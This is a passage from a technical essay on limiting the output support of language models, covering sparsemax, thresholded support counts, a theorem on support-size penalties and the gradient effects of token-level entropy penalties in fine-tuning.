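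Effective support does not distinguish correct tokens from incorrect ones. At one point in an algebra derivation, a model assigned probability 0.25 to each of four tokens: a plus sign and a minus sign, each with and without a leading space. These tokens represent only two mathematical choices, and choosing the wrong sign usually makes the result wrong. The effective support is 4, the same as for four equally likely, interchangeable wordings.

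### Counting above a threshold

A simpler approach is to ignore small probabilities. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) describes setting every probability below a threshold to zero as the common workaround when the softmax is not sparse enough. The distribution (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) then has three tokens with a threshold of 0.01 and one with a threshold of 0.1. A tail spread evenly over many very rare tokens disappears at either threshold, however much harm it does, because each token's probability is far below the threshold. The count is also still a step function, so it cannot serve as a training loss.

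A threshold on the total discarded probability avoids the problem of the vanishing tail. Goldreich (2019), in *On the Complexity of Estimating the Effective Support Size*, defines effective support size, loosely, as the support size of some nearby distribution. Distance here is total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If 5% may move, (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an effective support size of two. For the distribution with the even tail, if only 0.5% may move, half of the tail has to stay, and the effective support size is about 76,000. Goldreich's algorithms estimate effective support size from samples and the probabilities of individual outcomes, both of which a language model can supply.

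A threshold on each output's probability is of little use for whole outputs, since almost any long output would fall below it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, instead add up the probabilities of all the correct outputs to a question and count the questions whose total exceeds a threshold. They can't calculate that total directly, so they draw a fixed number of samples and check whether at least one is correct. A question with a total of 0.0001 has a 10% chance of passing with 1,024 samples and a 56% chance with 8,192, so comparisons between models need the same number of samples and the same decoding settings. This method measures whether the model can produce a correct answer in a practical number of samples, but not how many different wrong answers it can produce.

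### Output functions with exact zeros

The remaining option is to replace the softmax with a function that can return zero. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (Meister, Salesky and Cotterell, 2020) argues that a model should be able to give some sequences zero probability, because part of learning to generate language is learning which sequences should never occur, such as ungrammatical ones.

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero:

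$$\text{sparsemax}_i(z) = \max(z_i - \tau,\, 0)$$

$\tau$ is the value that makes the results sum to 1. For the "So long and thanks for" logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, $\tau$ is 0.55. "All" gets 0.65, "the" gets 0.35, and "your" and "that" get exactly zero.

Cross-entropy doesn't work with these outputs. If the demonstration contained "your", the loss would be −log 0, which is infinite, and one such token would give the entire training set a probability of zero. Martins and Astudillo therefore construct a different loss, whose gradient is the sparsemax output minus the target. If "the" is the demonstrated word, a descent step lowers the logit of "all", raises that of "the", and leaves those of "your" and "that" unchanged. If "your" is the demonstrated word, its logit rises even though its current probability is zero. The loss reaches zero once the demonstrated token's logit is at least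 1 above every other.

That margin is small for a language model. Two tokens whose logits differ by 1 have softmax probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, but sparsemax gives them 1 and 0. Sampling with sparsemax can therefore remove a good alternative along with the tail.

Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026), in *TS2*, train with a sparsemax loss but generate text with the ordinary softmax, so that close alternatives keep some probability. On its own, this combination leaves the tail unchecked. In the worst case, the right token is exactly 1 above all the others, which makes the sparsemax loss zero and stops training. With Qwen2.5's vocabulary, the softmax would then give the right token a probability of about 0.002%. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss:

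$$-\log \sum_{i \in S} \pi(i)$$

Here $\pi$ is the softmax distribution, and $S$ contains the demonstrated token and every token that sparsemax gives a positive probability. In the running example, where the demonstrated token is "the", $S$ contains "all" and "the". Their combined softmax probability is 0.77, so the term is 0.26. Unlike an entropy penalty, the term does not penalise an even split between the two words.

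Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on general instruction data. They compared TS2 with standard cross-entropy and with GEM, Li and colleagues' method for preserving diversity. The chat test compared the best of 32 responses, as scored by a reward model, with a response from GPT-4. The diversity score measures variety in short word sequences.

| Model | Method | Win rate against GPT-4 | Diversity score |
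|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Cross-entropy | 29.77% | 17.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GEM | 31.53% | 20.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TS2 | 33.12% | 23.78 |
| Qwen-2-7B | Cross-entropy | 31.41% | 17.23 |
| Qwen-2-7B | GEM | 33.89% | 24.35 |
| Qwen-2-7B | TS2 | 37.48% | 30.15 |

On the HumanEval programming problems, the Llama model trained with TS2 had a pass@100 of 87.0%, compared with 83.4% for GEM. Variety raises these scores because they allow many attempts, so they are not evidence of a lower verifier risk. That applies even more to a third result, in which TS2 averaged 88.88% on six general benchmarks with 32 responses per question and GEM averaged 75.69%. Several of those benchmarks are multiple-choice, and 32 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 99.99% of the time.

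When Xu and colleagues removed the second term in an ablation but still generated text with the softmax, diversity rose sharply and the win rate collapsed. So the tail that sparsemax training leaves behind is harmful once the softmax restores its probability. Adding the second term to ordinary cross-entropy, without the sparsemax loss, did poorly on both measures. The term can only lower the probability of tokens outside $S$, though, and apart from the demonstrated token, the model's logits determine which tokens are in $S$. If the model gave a wrong minus sign the same probability as the right plus sign, the minus sign would also be in $S$, and the term would not reduce its probability.

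## When penalising support size provably works

Penalising support size selects the right policy in the three-answer example, and Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove that a closely related penalty works for a much wider range of policy classes. Their learner chooses the policy in a class with the lowest average of this loss over the demonstrations:

$$-\log p(y) + \lambda\, S_\alpha(p)$$

Here $p$ is the policy's distribution over complete answers to a prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated answer, and $S_\alpha$ is the effective support size. The theorem has four premises:

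- The demonstrator's policy belongs to the class, and the demonstrator never gives a wrong answer.
- The class has finitely many support patterns. A support pattern records which answers a policy can give to each prompt, but not how likely they are. The three-answer class has infinitely many policies but only two patterns: answers 1 and 2 on every prompt, or all three answers on every prompt.
- Every probability that a policy in the class assigns is either zero or at least some positive number $\eta$. In the three-answer class, $\eta$ is 1/8.
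- As the number of demonstrations $m$ grows, the penalty strength $\lambda$ grows without limit and the order $\alpha$ falls to 0. Setting $\lambda = m$ and $\alpha = 1/m$ satisfies this.

Under these assumptions, the learner PAC-learns the class, so the same sample size is enough for every prompt distribution and every demonstrator in the class.

### The inequality and the three steps

The proof has to control verifier risk without knowing which answers are correct. Take one prompt, and let $r_h$ be the support of a policy $h$ and $r_*$ the support of the demonstrator. Every wrong answer lies outside $r_*$, and no answer has a probability above 1. The risk on this prompt is therefore at most the number of answers that are in $r_h$ but not in $r_*$. That number equals

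$$|r_* \setminus r_h| + |r_h| - |r_*|$$

where $r_* \setminus r_h$ contains the demonstrator's answers that $h$ never gives. The demonstrator gives each of them with probability at least $\eta$, so there can be at most $1/\eta$ times their total probability. Averaging over prompts $X$ and demonstrated answers $Y$ gives

$$R(h) \le \frac{1}{\eta}\,P\big(Y \notin r_h(X)\big) + \mathbb{E}|r_h(X)| - \mathbb{E}|r_*(X)|$$

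Verifier risk is thus at most the missed support, weighted by $1/\eta$, plus the excess support size. In the three-answer example, a rival misses nothing and has one answer too many, so the bound is 1, while its actual risk is 1/4. A policy that always gives answer 1 misses half of the demonstrations but has one answer fewer than $u$. Since $\eta$ only has to be the demonstrator's smallest probability, which is 1/2, the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0. This equals the actual risk, because answer 1 is always correct.

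The proof then reaches the actual loss in three steps. The first step uses a loss equal to the support size, plus $1/\eta$ if the demonstrated answer is outside the policy's support. The expected value of this loss is the right-hand side of the inequality plus a constant. Because the loss depends only on the support pattern, and there are finitely many patterns, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the gap between a sample average and the true average, can be applied to all of them at once. With enough demonstrations, the policy that does best on the sample does almost as well as the demonstrator on new prompts.

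Work on classifiers that return a set of labels helps explain the charge of $1/\eta$. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) minimises the average size of the set while limiting the probability that it misses the true label. The solution keeps every label whose probability is above a threshold. Similarly, adding an answer to a support raises the loss by 1 and lowers it by $1/\eta$ times the demonstrator's probability for that answer, so the loss falls overall if that probability is above $\eta$. The answers that meet this threshold are exactly those the demonstrator gives.

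The second step replaces the charge with cross-entropy. A policy that gives a demonstrated answer zero probability now has infinite loss, which rules it out. The average cross-entropies of the remaining policies differ by at most $\log(1/\eta)$. Relative to the penalty, this difference is at most $\log(1/\eta)/\lambda$, which vanishes as $\lambda$ grows. In the limit, the learner picks the smallest support compatible with all the demonstrations, and the probabilities of the demonstrated answers no longer affect its choice as long as they are nonzero.

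The third step replaces support size with $S_\alpha$. Because of the lower limit $\eta$, the difference between the two goes to 0 uniformly over all policies as $\alpha$ falls to 0.

### Repairing the three-answer example

The best-fitting rival's average cross-entropy is 0.223 lower than $u$'s, but its support is larger by one answer. A penalty on support size therefore selects $u$ when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.223. Shannon entropy also ranks the two policies correctly, at 0.900 for the rival and 0.693 for $u$. These entropies differ by only 0.207, so with an entropy penalty $\lambda$ must exceed 0.223/0.207, or about 1.08.

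The result changes if the rivals are more confident, with each giving 0.9 to one correct answer, 0.05 to the other and 0.05 to the wrong one. They are then wrong 5% of the time, and the best-fitting one has a cross-entropy of 0.105. The table shows how large $\lambda$ must be for each penalty to select $u$ if no prompt repeats.

| Penalty | Rivals with 5/8, 1/8, 1/4 | Rivals with 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
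|---|---|---|
| Support size | 0.223 | 0.588 |
| $S_{0.25}$ | 0.264 | 1.52 |
| $S_1$ (exponential of the entropy) | 0.485 | never |
| Shannon entropy | 1.08 | never |

The confident rivals have an entropy of 0.394, lower than $u$'s, so an entropy penalty adds to their advantage. With many demonstrations of every prompt, cross-entropy alone correctly selects $u$, because each rival gives about half of the demonstrations a probability of only 0.05. An entropy penalty with $\lambda$ above 2.87 selects a rival instead, however many demonstrations there are.

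The theorem avoids this failure by letting $\alpha$ fall as $m$ grows. With $\lambda = m$ and $\alpha = 1/m$, the learner picks a confident rival after one or two demonstrations and $u$ from the third onwards. But Dhanakshirur and colleagues train their main models with Shannon entropy, which keeps $\alpha$ at 1, so the theorem does not cover that loss. They acknowledge that it does not predict which order works better at a fixed sample size.

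### How many demonstrations the theorem asks for

For $\lambda = m$ and $\alpha = 1/m$, the theorem guarantees a verifier risk of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the number of demonstrations is at least the largest of

$$\frac{32}{\eta^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{3|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}, \qquad \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad 1+\frac{\log\eta}{\log(1-\eta\varepsilon/4)}$$

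where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of support patterns. For the three-answer class, with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the three values are about 980,000, 83 and 665. The learner therefore needs about 980,000 demonstrations for the guarantee, and $\lambda$ would also be about 980,000. The corresponding bounds for the losses in the first and second steps are about 224,000 and 552,000.

A single demonstration is enough for this class with a support-size penalty and $\lambda$ above 0.223. If the demonstrator is $u$, the learner selects $u$ whatever the demonstration is. If the demonstrator is one of the rivals, it sometimes gives answer 3, so answer 3 must be correct too, and no policy in the class can give a wrong answer.

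The general bound is also far higher than the one for the weighted-vote learner of Joshi and colleagues. They show that a learner can treat each possible support of a perfect demonstrator as if it were a candidate answer key. Their guarantee then applies to exactly the classes in the theorem, with a verifier risk of at most

$$\frac{16\log|\mathcal{R}| + 12\log(2/\delta)}{m}$$

For two patterns, about 554 demonstrations bring this below 0.1. The bound does not depend on $\eta$ or the number of possible answers. Chakraborty and Ma prove that, for a perfect demonstrator and a single response, no learner can improve on this dependence on $|\mathcal{R}|$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

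A learner that penalises support size depends somewhat on $\eta$, as a class with two policies shows. Suppose answers 1, 2 and 3 are correct, and the demonstrator gives them with probabilities 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. The only other policy gives answer 1 with probability 1/2 and a wrong answer, 4, with probability 1/2. As long as every demonstration shows answer 1, both policies are compatible with the data and the wrong one has the smaller support. A learner with $\lambda$ above 0.69 therefore selects a policy that is wrong half the time until answer 2 or 3 appears. That takes 500 demonstrations on average, and about 1,500 for a 95% chance.

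Cross-entropy alone would select the right policy from the first demonstration. So would cross-entropy with an entropy penalty, because the demonstrator's entropy is only 0.016. Joshi and colleagues' learner would answer 1 straight away, since both supports contain it. Penalising support size can thus make a learner worse for a long time before the theorem's guarantee takes effect. The theorem requires about 15 billion demonstrations in this class, though, which far overstates how long the learner stays worse.

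### Demonstrators who err or lie outside the class

In Joshi and colleagues' example with one policy per answer key, the policy class does not contain the demonstrator, and a support penalty favours the false key. If the class also contained a policy that always gives the demonstrated answer, the learner would select it because it would have the lowest cross-entropy and the smallest support.

The premise that the demonstrator never errs is just as important. Suppose the demonstrator in the original three-answer example normally follows $u$ but 1% of the time gives answer 3, which is wrong. One such mistake makes the loss of $u$ infinite, and 100 demonstrations have a 63% chance of including at least one. Every remaining policy has a support of three answers, so a penalty on support size cannot distinguish between them. Cross-entropy then selects a rival that is wrong 25% of the time, even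 if the class contains the demonstrator's actual policy.

Joshi and colleagues handle such mistakes by lowering the weight of a key that rejects a demonstration instead of setting it to zero. An imperfect demonstrator still adds a $1/\varepsilon^2$ term to the number of demonstrations, but with this update the term is multiplied by the demonstrator's error rate. If the error rate is 1%, this term exceeds the usual $1/\varepsilon$ term only if the learner has to come within one percentage point of the demonstrator's accuracy.

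### Policies that memorise

Without the limit on support patterns, a class can contain policies that memorise the demonstrations. For example, we can extend the three-answer class with one policy for every possible set of demonstrations on different prompts. Each added policy always gives the demonstrated answer on the prompts in its set, and always gives the wrong answer, 3, on every other prompt.

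For any set of demonstrations, one of these policies has zero cross-entropy, zero entropy, a support size of one, and $S_\alpha = 1$ at every order. It therefore beats $u$ under all the penalties above, for any $\lambda$. With 100 demonstrations from a pool of 4,950 prompts, the selected policy is wrong on 98% of the pool. The theorem does not apply, because the extended class has infinitely many support patterns.

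Part of this failure would occur even without the penalty. Hanneke and colleagues determine exactly which classes of answer keys are learnable from a perfect demonstrator when each prompt has at most $\ell$ correct answers. They form new keys by intersecting up to $\ell+1$ of the original ones, so a new key accepts only the answers that all the intersected keys accept. The original class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the class of these intersections is learnable from full sets of correct answers. The memorising policies don't meet this condition because the correct answer to one prompt gives no information about the next, so no learner could succeed with every demonstrator in the extended class.

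A small change gives a class that is trivial to learn but still defeats the penalty. Let $u$ be the demonstrator again, and let each memorising policy behave as follows:

- If the demonstrated answer was 1, it gives 0.9 to answer 1 and 0.1 to answer 3.
- If the demonstrated answer was 2, it gives 0.9 to answer 2 and 0.1 to answer 1.
- On every other prompt, it gives 0.9 to answer 3 and 0.1 to answer 1.

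Every policy in this class can give answer 1 on every prompt, so a learner that always answers 1 is right whichever policy is the demonstrator, even with no demonstrations. But the memorising policy that matches the data has the same support size as $u$, a lower cross-entropy and a lower entropy. The penalised loss therefore selects it at every $\lambda$ and every order, and 90% of its answers to new prompts are wrong. Learnability alone is thus not enough for minimising the penalised loss to work, and the guarantee also depends on the number of support patterns being finite.

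A neural network with finite-precision weights does meet the premise, because it has finitely many possible settings, but the number of support patterns can still be so large that the guarantee is useless. A million 32-bit parameters allow up to $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ patterns. Even with $\eta = 1/8$ and an error of 0.1, the theorem would require about 4.5 trillion demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues' bound would require about 3.5 billion. These counts are calculated as if every setting were equally plausible, whereas fine-tuning usually stays fairly close to the pretrained model.

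### Why a softmax model makes the theorem empty

Dhanakshirur and colleagues regard the lower limit $\eta$ as natural for language models, because the softmax gives every token sequence a nonzero probability. They add in a footnote that the assumption holds with a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length. This is true of a single model if prompts are also limited in length, since the model then assigns only finitely many probabilities and the smallest can serve as $\eta$. But a class of models needs one $\eta$ that holds for all of them. If the weights can be arbitrarily large, some model in the class will assign a probability below any proposed limit. Bounded or finite-precision weights would rule this out.

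The softmax causes a more serious problem for the premise about the demonstrator. If every policy in the class is a softmax model and the demonstrator is one of them, the demonstrator gives every possible output a nonzero probability. Since the demonstrator never errs, every possible output must be correct, including gibberish. All policies then have zero verifier risk before any training, so the theorem is trivially true.

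A human demonstrator who never writes a wrong solution has a smaller support but is not in the class, so the theorem does not apply. The inequality behind the theorem still holds. A softmax model misses none of the demonstrator's answers, and its excess support consists of nearly all possible outputs. For outputs of 200 tokens from the Qwen2.5 vocabulary, the inequality bounds the verifier risk by about $10^{1036}$, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

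A model that outputs exact zeros, such as one using sparsemax, could satisfy the premises. But the second step of the proof relies on infinite cross-entropies, which make such a model impossible to train with this loss.

Dhanakshirur and colleagues concede part of this in an appendix, where they write that $1/\eta$ is "astronomically large" for a softmax and that the sample sizes at which the guarantee for small orders takes effect are far too large to attain. Their conclusion adds that $\lambda$ is hard to choose because the smallest nonzero probability is usually unknown. A 200-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 puts $\eta$ below about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. With two support patterns and an error of 0.1, the theorem would then require at least $3 \times 10^{22}$ demonstrations, and more in practice, because the least likely outputs are far less probable than this solution.

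### A thresholded support as a repair

A natural fix is to count only outputs with probability at least some threshold $\tau$. Wu and colleagues use a threshold for a similar reason when they measure which questions a model can solve. Training can make a correct output likely enough to sample in practice without changing the model's nominal support.

Let $T_h$ be the set of outputs to which $h$ gives a probability of at least $\tau$. The argument behind the inequality then gives

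$$R(h) \le \frac{1}{\eta}\,P\big(Y \notin T_h(X)\big) + \mathbb{E}|T_h(X)| - \mathbb{E}|r_*(X)| + \text{tail}$$

The tail is the average total probability that $h$ gives to outputs below the threshold. In this version, $\eta$ limits only the demonstrator's probabilities, so the model can be a softmax while the demonstrator has exact zeros. The demonstrator doesn't have to be in the class either, as long as some model in the class has exactly the demonstrator's answers above the threshold. The theorem's first step then carries over, apart from the tail.

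Counting outputs above a threshold does not limit the tail, so either the loss or the decoding procedure must limit it. If decoding drops every output below $\tau$ and rescales the rest, the tail term disappears. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes practical methods that do this for tokens, setting a threshold at each step and removing every token below it. Raising the threshold is better for excluding tokens outside the true support, but it reduces variety. Removing unlikely tokens can still leave wrong outputs, because a sequence of fairly likely tokens can end in a wrong answer.

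The second step does not carry over, because cross-entropy is never infinite for a softmax. Suppose the demonstrator is $u$, the threshold is 0.05, and the class contains two constant policies:

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 (wrong) | Answers above the threshold | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.703 |
| Bad | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 1 | 5.298 |

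With $\eta = 1/2$, the first step's loss is 2 for the good policy and 3 for the bad one, so minimising it selects the good policy. With cross-entropy plus a penalty on the thresholded count, the bad policy has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 4.6. With a Shannon entropy penalty instead, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds 6.8. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to grow without limit, but in a softmax class, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the penalty outweigh the demonstrations, and the learner selects a confidently wrong policy. A repaired theorem would need either an upper limit on $\lambda$ or the first step's explicit penalty for missed answers.

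The thresholded count is also impractical for long outputs. Counting the 200-token solution, which has a probability of $7 \times 10^{-10}$, requires a threshold at least that low. Up to about 1.4 billion outputs could then exceed the threshold, too many to find and count for every training prompt. A workable training loss has to use something the model already computes, such as its next-token distribution.

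## Token-level entropy as a training penalty

At every position of a demonstration, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, but cross-entropy uses only one of them. Dhanakshirur and colleagues also use the rest. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $T$ tokens, they minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[-\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

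The first term is cross-entropy and the second is token-level entropy, weighted by the penalty strength $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the demonstrated token after "So long and thanks for" is "all", the loss at that position is 2.03, the sum of 0.82 from cross-entropy and 1.21 from entropy.

### Departures from the theorem

This loss differs from the one in the theorem in four ways.

| | Theorem | Training |
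|---|---|---|
| Order α | Falls to 0 as the number of demonstrations grows | 1 (Shannon) |
| Penalty strength λ | Grows without limit | Fixed |
| Penalised quantity | Effective support size | Its logarithm |
| Distribution | Over complete answers | Over the next token, at each position of the demonstration |

The order matters because an entropy penalty of any strength can select the wrong policy, as it does with the confident rivals in the three-answer example.

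The guarantee does not hold for a fixed $\lambda$, because one term in the proof's bound on verifier risk, $\log(1/\eta)/\lambda$, shrinks only if $\lambda$ grows. With $\lambda = 8$, this term is 0.26 for $\eta = 1/8$. If $\eta$ is as small as the probability of a typical 200-token solution, about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, the term is 2.6, and the bound is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Fixing $\lambda$ is still sensible for a softmax model, since a large enough penalty selects a confidently wrong policy.

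Taking the logarithm of the effective support size is a milder change. It preserves the ranking of any two distributions but can change the ranking of averages. Suppose one model has effective support sizes of 1 and 100 at two positions, and another has 12 at both. The first has the larger average size (50.5 against 12) but the smaller average entropy (2.30 against 2.48). An entropy penalty therefore gives less weight to a few very uncertain positions than a penalty on the size itself would.

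Computing entropy over tokens instead of complete answers is the most serious of the four changes, because the loss no longer measures how widely the model spreads its probability over complete answers.

### Token entropy and sequence entropy

Entropy does have an exact rule for breaking a whole output into tokens. As Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, set out, the entropy of the distribution over outputs is a sum over positions:

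$$H(Y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Even small token-level entropies allow a very large number of outputs when summed over a long sequence. If the average is 0.3 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), each position has an effective support of only 1.35 tokens. Over 200 positions, the sum is 60 nats, which corresponds to $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$, effective outputs. Reducing that number to about seven would require an average of 0.01 nats.

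*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that most tokens in model-written step-by-step solutions have low entropy and a small minority have high entropy. An average entropy of 0.3 could come from 180 positions with no uncertainty and 20 positions with an even choice among 20 tokens, which again allows $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, outputs. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) describes a variant that minimises entropy only at the most uncertain tokens, alongside losses that train a small model to match a larger one.

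The expectation in the formula is over prefixes that the model generates. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, prove that the sum of the token-level entropies along a sampled output is an unbiased estimate of the sequence entropy. The proof requires the output to be sampled from the model, but Dhanakshirur and colleagues sum along a demonstration that someone else wrote.

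The sum of token entropies along a demonstration can be much lower than the sequence entropy. Suppose a model generates two tokens, and gives the demonstrated first token a probability of 0.3 and a rival 0.7. After the demonstrated token, only one second token is possible, but after the rival, 100 tokens are equally likely. The sequence entropy is 0.61 + 0.7 × 4.61 = 3.83 nats, or about 46 effective outputs. The sum along the demonstration is only 0.61 nats, or 1.8 effective outputs, because it leaves out the 100 tokens that could follow the rival.

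The gradients of sequence entropy and token-level entropy point in opposite directions here, so the token-level penalty used in training pushes probability toward the rival, while a penalty on sequence entropy would push it toward the demonstrated token. Moving 0.01 of probability from the rival to the demonstrated token lowers the sequence entropy by about 0.038, because fewer samples reach the uncertain branch. The same move raises the token-level entropy at the first position by about 0.008, because it makes the split more even.

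Huang and colleagues identify the missing part. Write $\hat H(y)$ for the summed token-level entropies along an output. The gradient of the sequence entropy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat H(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \hat H(y)\big]$$

Descent on the first term makes the model less likely to produce outputs that lead through positions where it is uncertain about the next token, and descent on the second concentrates its next-token distributions along the outputs it does produce. A method that minimises token-level entropy on a fixed text omits the first term. If that text is a set of demonstrations, the method also averages the second term over prefixes from the demonstrations instead of from the model's own outputs.

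Long outputs make this worse. Even if a model gives every token of a 200-token demonstration a probability of 0.99, 87% of its samples will differ from the demonstration at some point, often by using an equally good wording. The model then continues from prefixes for which the penalty was never computed.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had base models with up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy per token rose as the models wrote, whereas the negative log-probability they gave to human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Low uncertainty on human prefixes is therefore poor evidence of low uncertainty on a model's own. But instruction tuning lowered the entropy, and the largest tuned models had less entropy than their loss on human text. Dhanakshirur and colleagues start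 from instruction-tuned models, so the gap between entropy and loss on human text could be smaller or reversed in their case.

Several related methods measure entropy on the model's own outputs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest one, which fine-tunes a model to lower its token-level entropy on unlabelled outputs it has sampled, without demonstrations. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the same average entropy over sampled outputs in its more common role, as a bonus that encourages exploration in reinforcement learning. Sampling makes these methods slower than a penalty computed on demonstrations, because the model has to produce 200 tokens one after another, whereas it can process all the positions of a demonstration in a single parallel pass.

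The additive formula also holds only for Shannon entropy. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give the corresponding rule for Rényi entropy of order $\beta$, which weights each prefix in proportion to its probability raised to the power $\beta$. At orders near 0, almost all possible prefixes count equally, however unlikely the model is to produce them. A penalty on complete outputs at the orders the theorem favours would therefore depend mostly on how the model continues improbable, nonsensical prefixes.

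### The gradient of the penalty

At a single position, the effect on the logits has a simple form. Let $p$ be the next-token distribution and $z_j$ the logit of token $j$. The derivative of the softmax is $\partial p_i/\partial z_j = p_i(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - p_j)$, where the bracketed indicator is 1 for the token itself and 0 otherwise. Differentiating the entropy and substituting this gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j(\log p_j + 1) + p_j\sum_i p_i(\log p_i + 1)$$

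The sum equals $1 - H$, so the ones cancel:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j(\log p_j + H)$$

*CE-GPPO* (2025) contains the same derivation for reinforcement learning. A descent step of size $\eta$ on the penalty changes each logit by $\eta\lambda\, p_j(\log p_j + H)$. This is positive when $p_j$ is above $e^{-H}$, a threshold that Li, He and colleagues (2026) also derive in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. The threshold is the reciprocal of the effective support size, $e^{H}$. If the model is effectively choosing among three tokens, the step raises the logits of tokens with more than a third of the probability and lowers the rest.

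For "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.21, so the threshold is 0.30. A step raises the logits of "all" (0.44) and "the" (0.33) and lowers those of "your" (0.15) and "that" (0.08). The changes across all logits always sum to zero. The most probable token is never below the threshold, so no step lowers its logit. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports a matching pattern in a trained model, whose logits shifted in favor of tokens that already had high probability.

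The factor $p_j$ makes the direct push on the far tail tiny. The downward push is largest for tokens whose probability is about 37% of the threshold, where $p_j = e^{-(H+1)}$. At an entropy of 0.3, a token with probability 0.1 is pushed down about 15,000 times as hard as a token with probability one in a million.

The penalty can still shrink the tail indirectly. In the earlier distribution, one token has probability 0.99 and the rest of the Qwen2.5 vocabulary shares 0.01 evenly. With $\lambda = 1$ and a step of 0.1, the penalty raises the top logit by 0.016 and lowers each tail logit by about one ten-millionth. The tail's total share falls from 1% to 0.984%, almost entirely because the top logit has risen. If the top token is the demonstrated one, cross-entropy alone raises its logit by only 0.001, so the penalty keeps shrinking the tail when cross-entropy has nearly stopped.

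### When the model prefers a rival

The penalty and cross-entropy conflict when the demonstrated token is below the threshold. Combining the two gradients, a step changes the logit of the demonstrated token $c$ by

$$\eta\big[1 - p_c + \lambda\, p_c(\log p_c + H)\big]$$

and that of any other token $j$ by

$$\eta\, p_j\big[\lambda(\log p_j + H) - 1\big]$$

Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to a rival token, 0.3 to the demonstrated token and 0.1 to a third. The entropy is 0.898 and the threshold is 0.407, so only the rival's probability is above it. Cross-entropy lowers the rival's logit at a rate of 0.6 and the penalty raises it at a rate of $0.232\lambda$, so the logit rises when $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.6. Cross-entropy raises the demonstrated token's logit at a rate of 0.7 and the penalty lowers it at a rate of $0.092\lambda$, so that logit falls when $\lambda$ exceeds about 7.6.

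The probabilities change direction at different values of $\lambda$ than the logits do. The rival's probability rises when $\lambda$ is above about 3.3, and the demonstrated token's probability falls when $\lambda$ is above about 4.5. The table shows the result of one step of size 0.1.

| λ | Change in rival's logit | Change in demonstrated token's logit | Rival's probability after | Demonstrated token's probability after | Third token's probability after |
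|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.060 | +0.070 | 0.573 | 0.326 | 0.100 |
| 1 | −0.037 | +0.061 | 0.581 | 0.320 | 0.098 |
| 3 | +0.010 | +0.042 | 0.598 | 0.309 | 0.094 |
| 4 | +0.033 | +0.033 | 0.606 | 0.303 | 0.091 |
| 8 | +0.126 | −0.003 | 0.637 | 0.280 | 0.083 |

These values of $\lambda$ are not extreme. Dhanakshirur and colleagues trained with strengths of up to 8.

The conflict arises because the distribution must temporarily become more uncertain before the demonstrated token can overtake a rival, and the penalty discourages that uncertainty. In this example, training on cross-entropy alone raises the entropy from 0.898 to 0.915 because it moves the distribution towards an even split. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same expression, $p_j(\log p_j + H)$, to predict such changes. Raising a token's logit lowers entropy if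 the token's probability is above the threshold and increases it if the probability is below.

A strong entropy penalty can prevent a model from learning a demonstrated token. If only that token and one rival have any probability, training always raises the demonstrated token's probability when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below about 3.59. At $\lambda = 8$, a demonstrated token that starts with a probability below 0.43 settles near 0.04, and the rival keeps the other 0.96. Repeating the demonstration doesn't help, because the gradients of the demonstration loss and the penalty cancel at that point.

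This is harmful if the rival token is an error, such as a wrong minus sign. If the rival is an equally good wording, verifier risk need not change. The calculation also treats one position in isolation. In a real network, demonstrations of similar problems change the same weights and can lift the demonstrated token over the threshold before the penalty suppresses it.

### Masking, precision and memory

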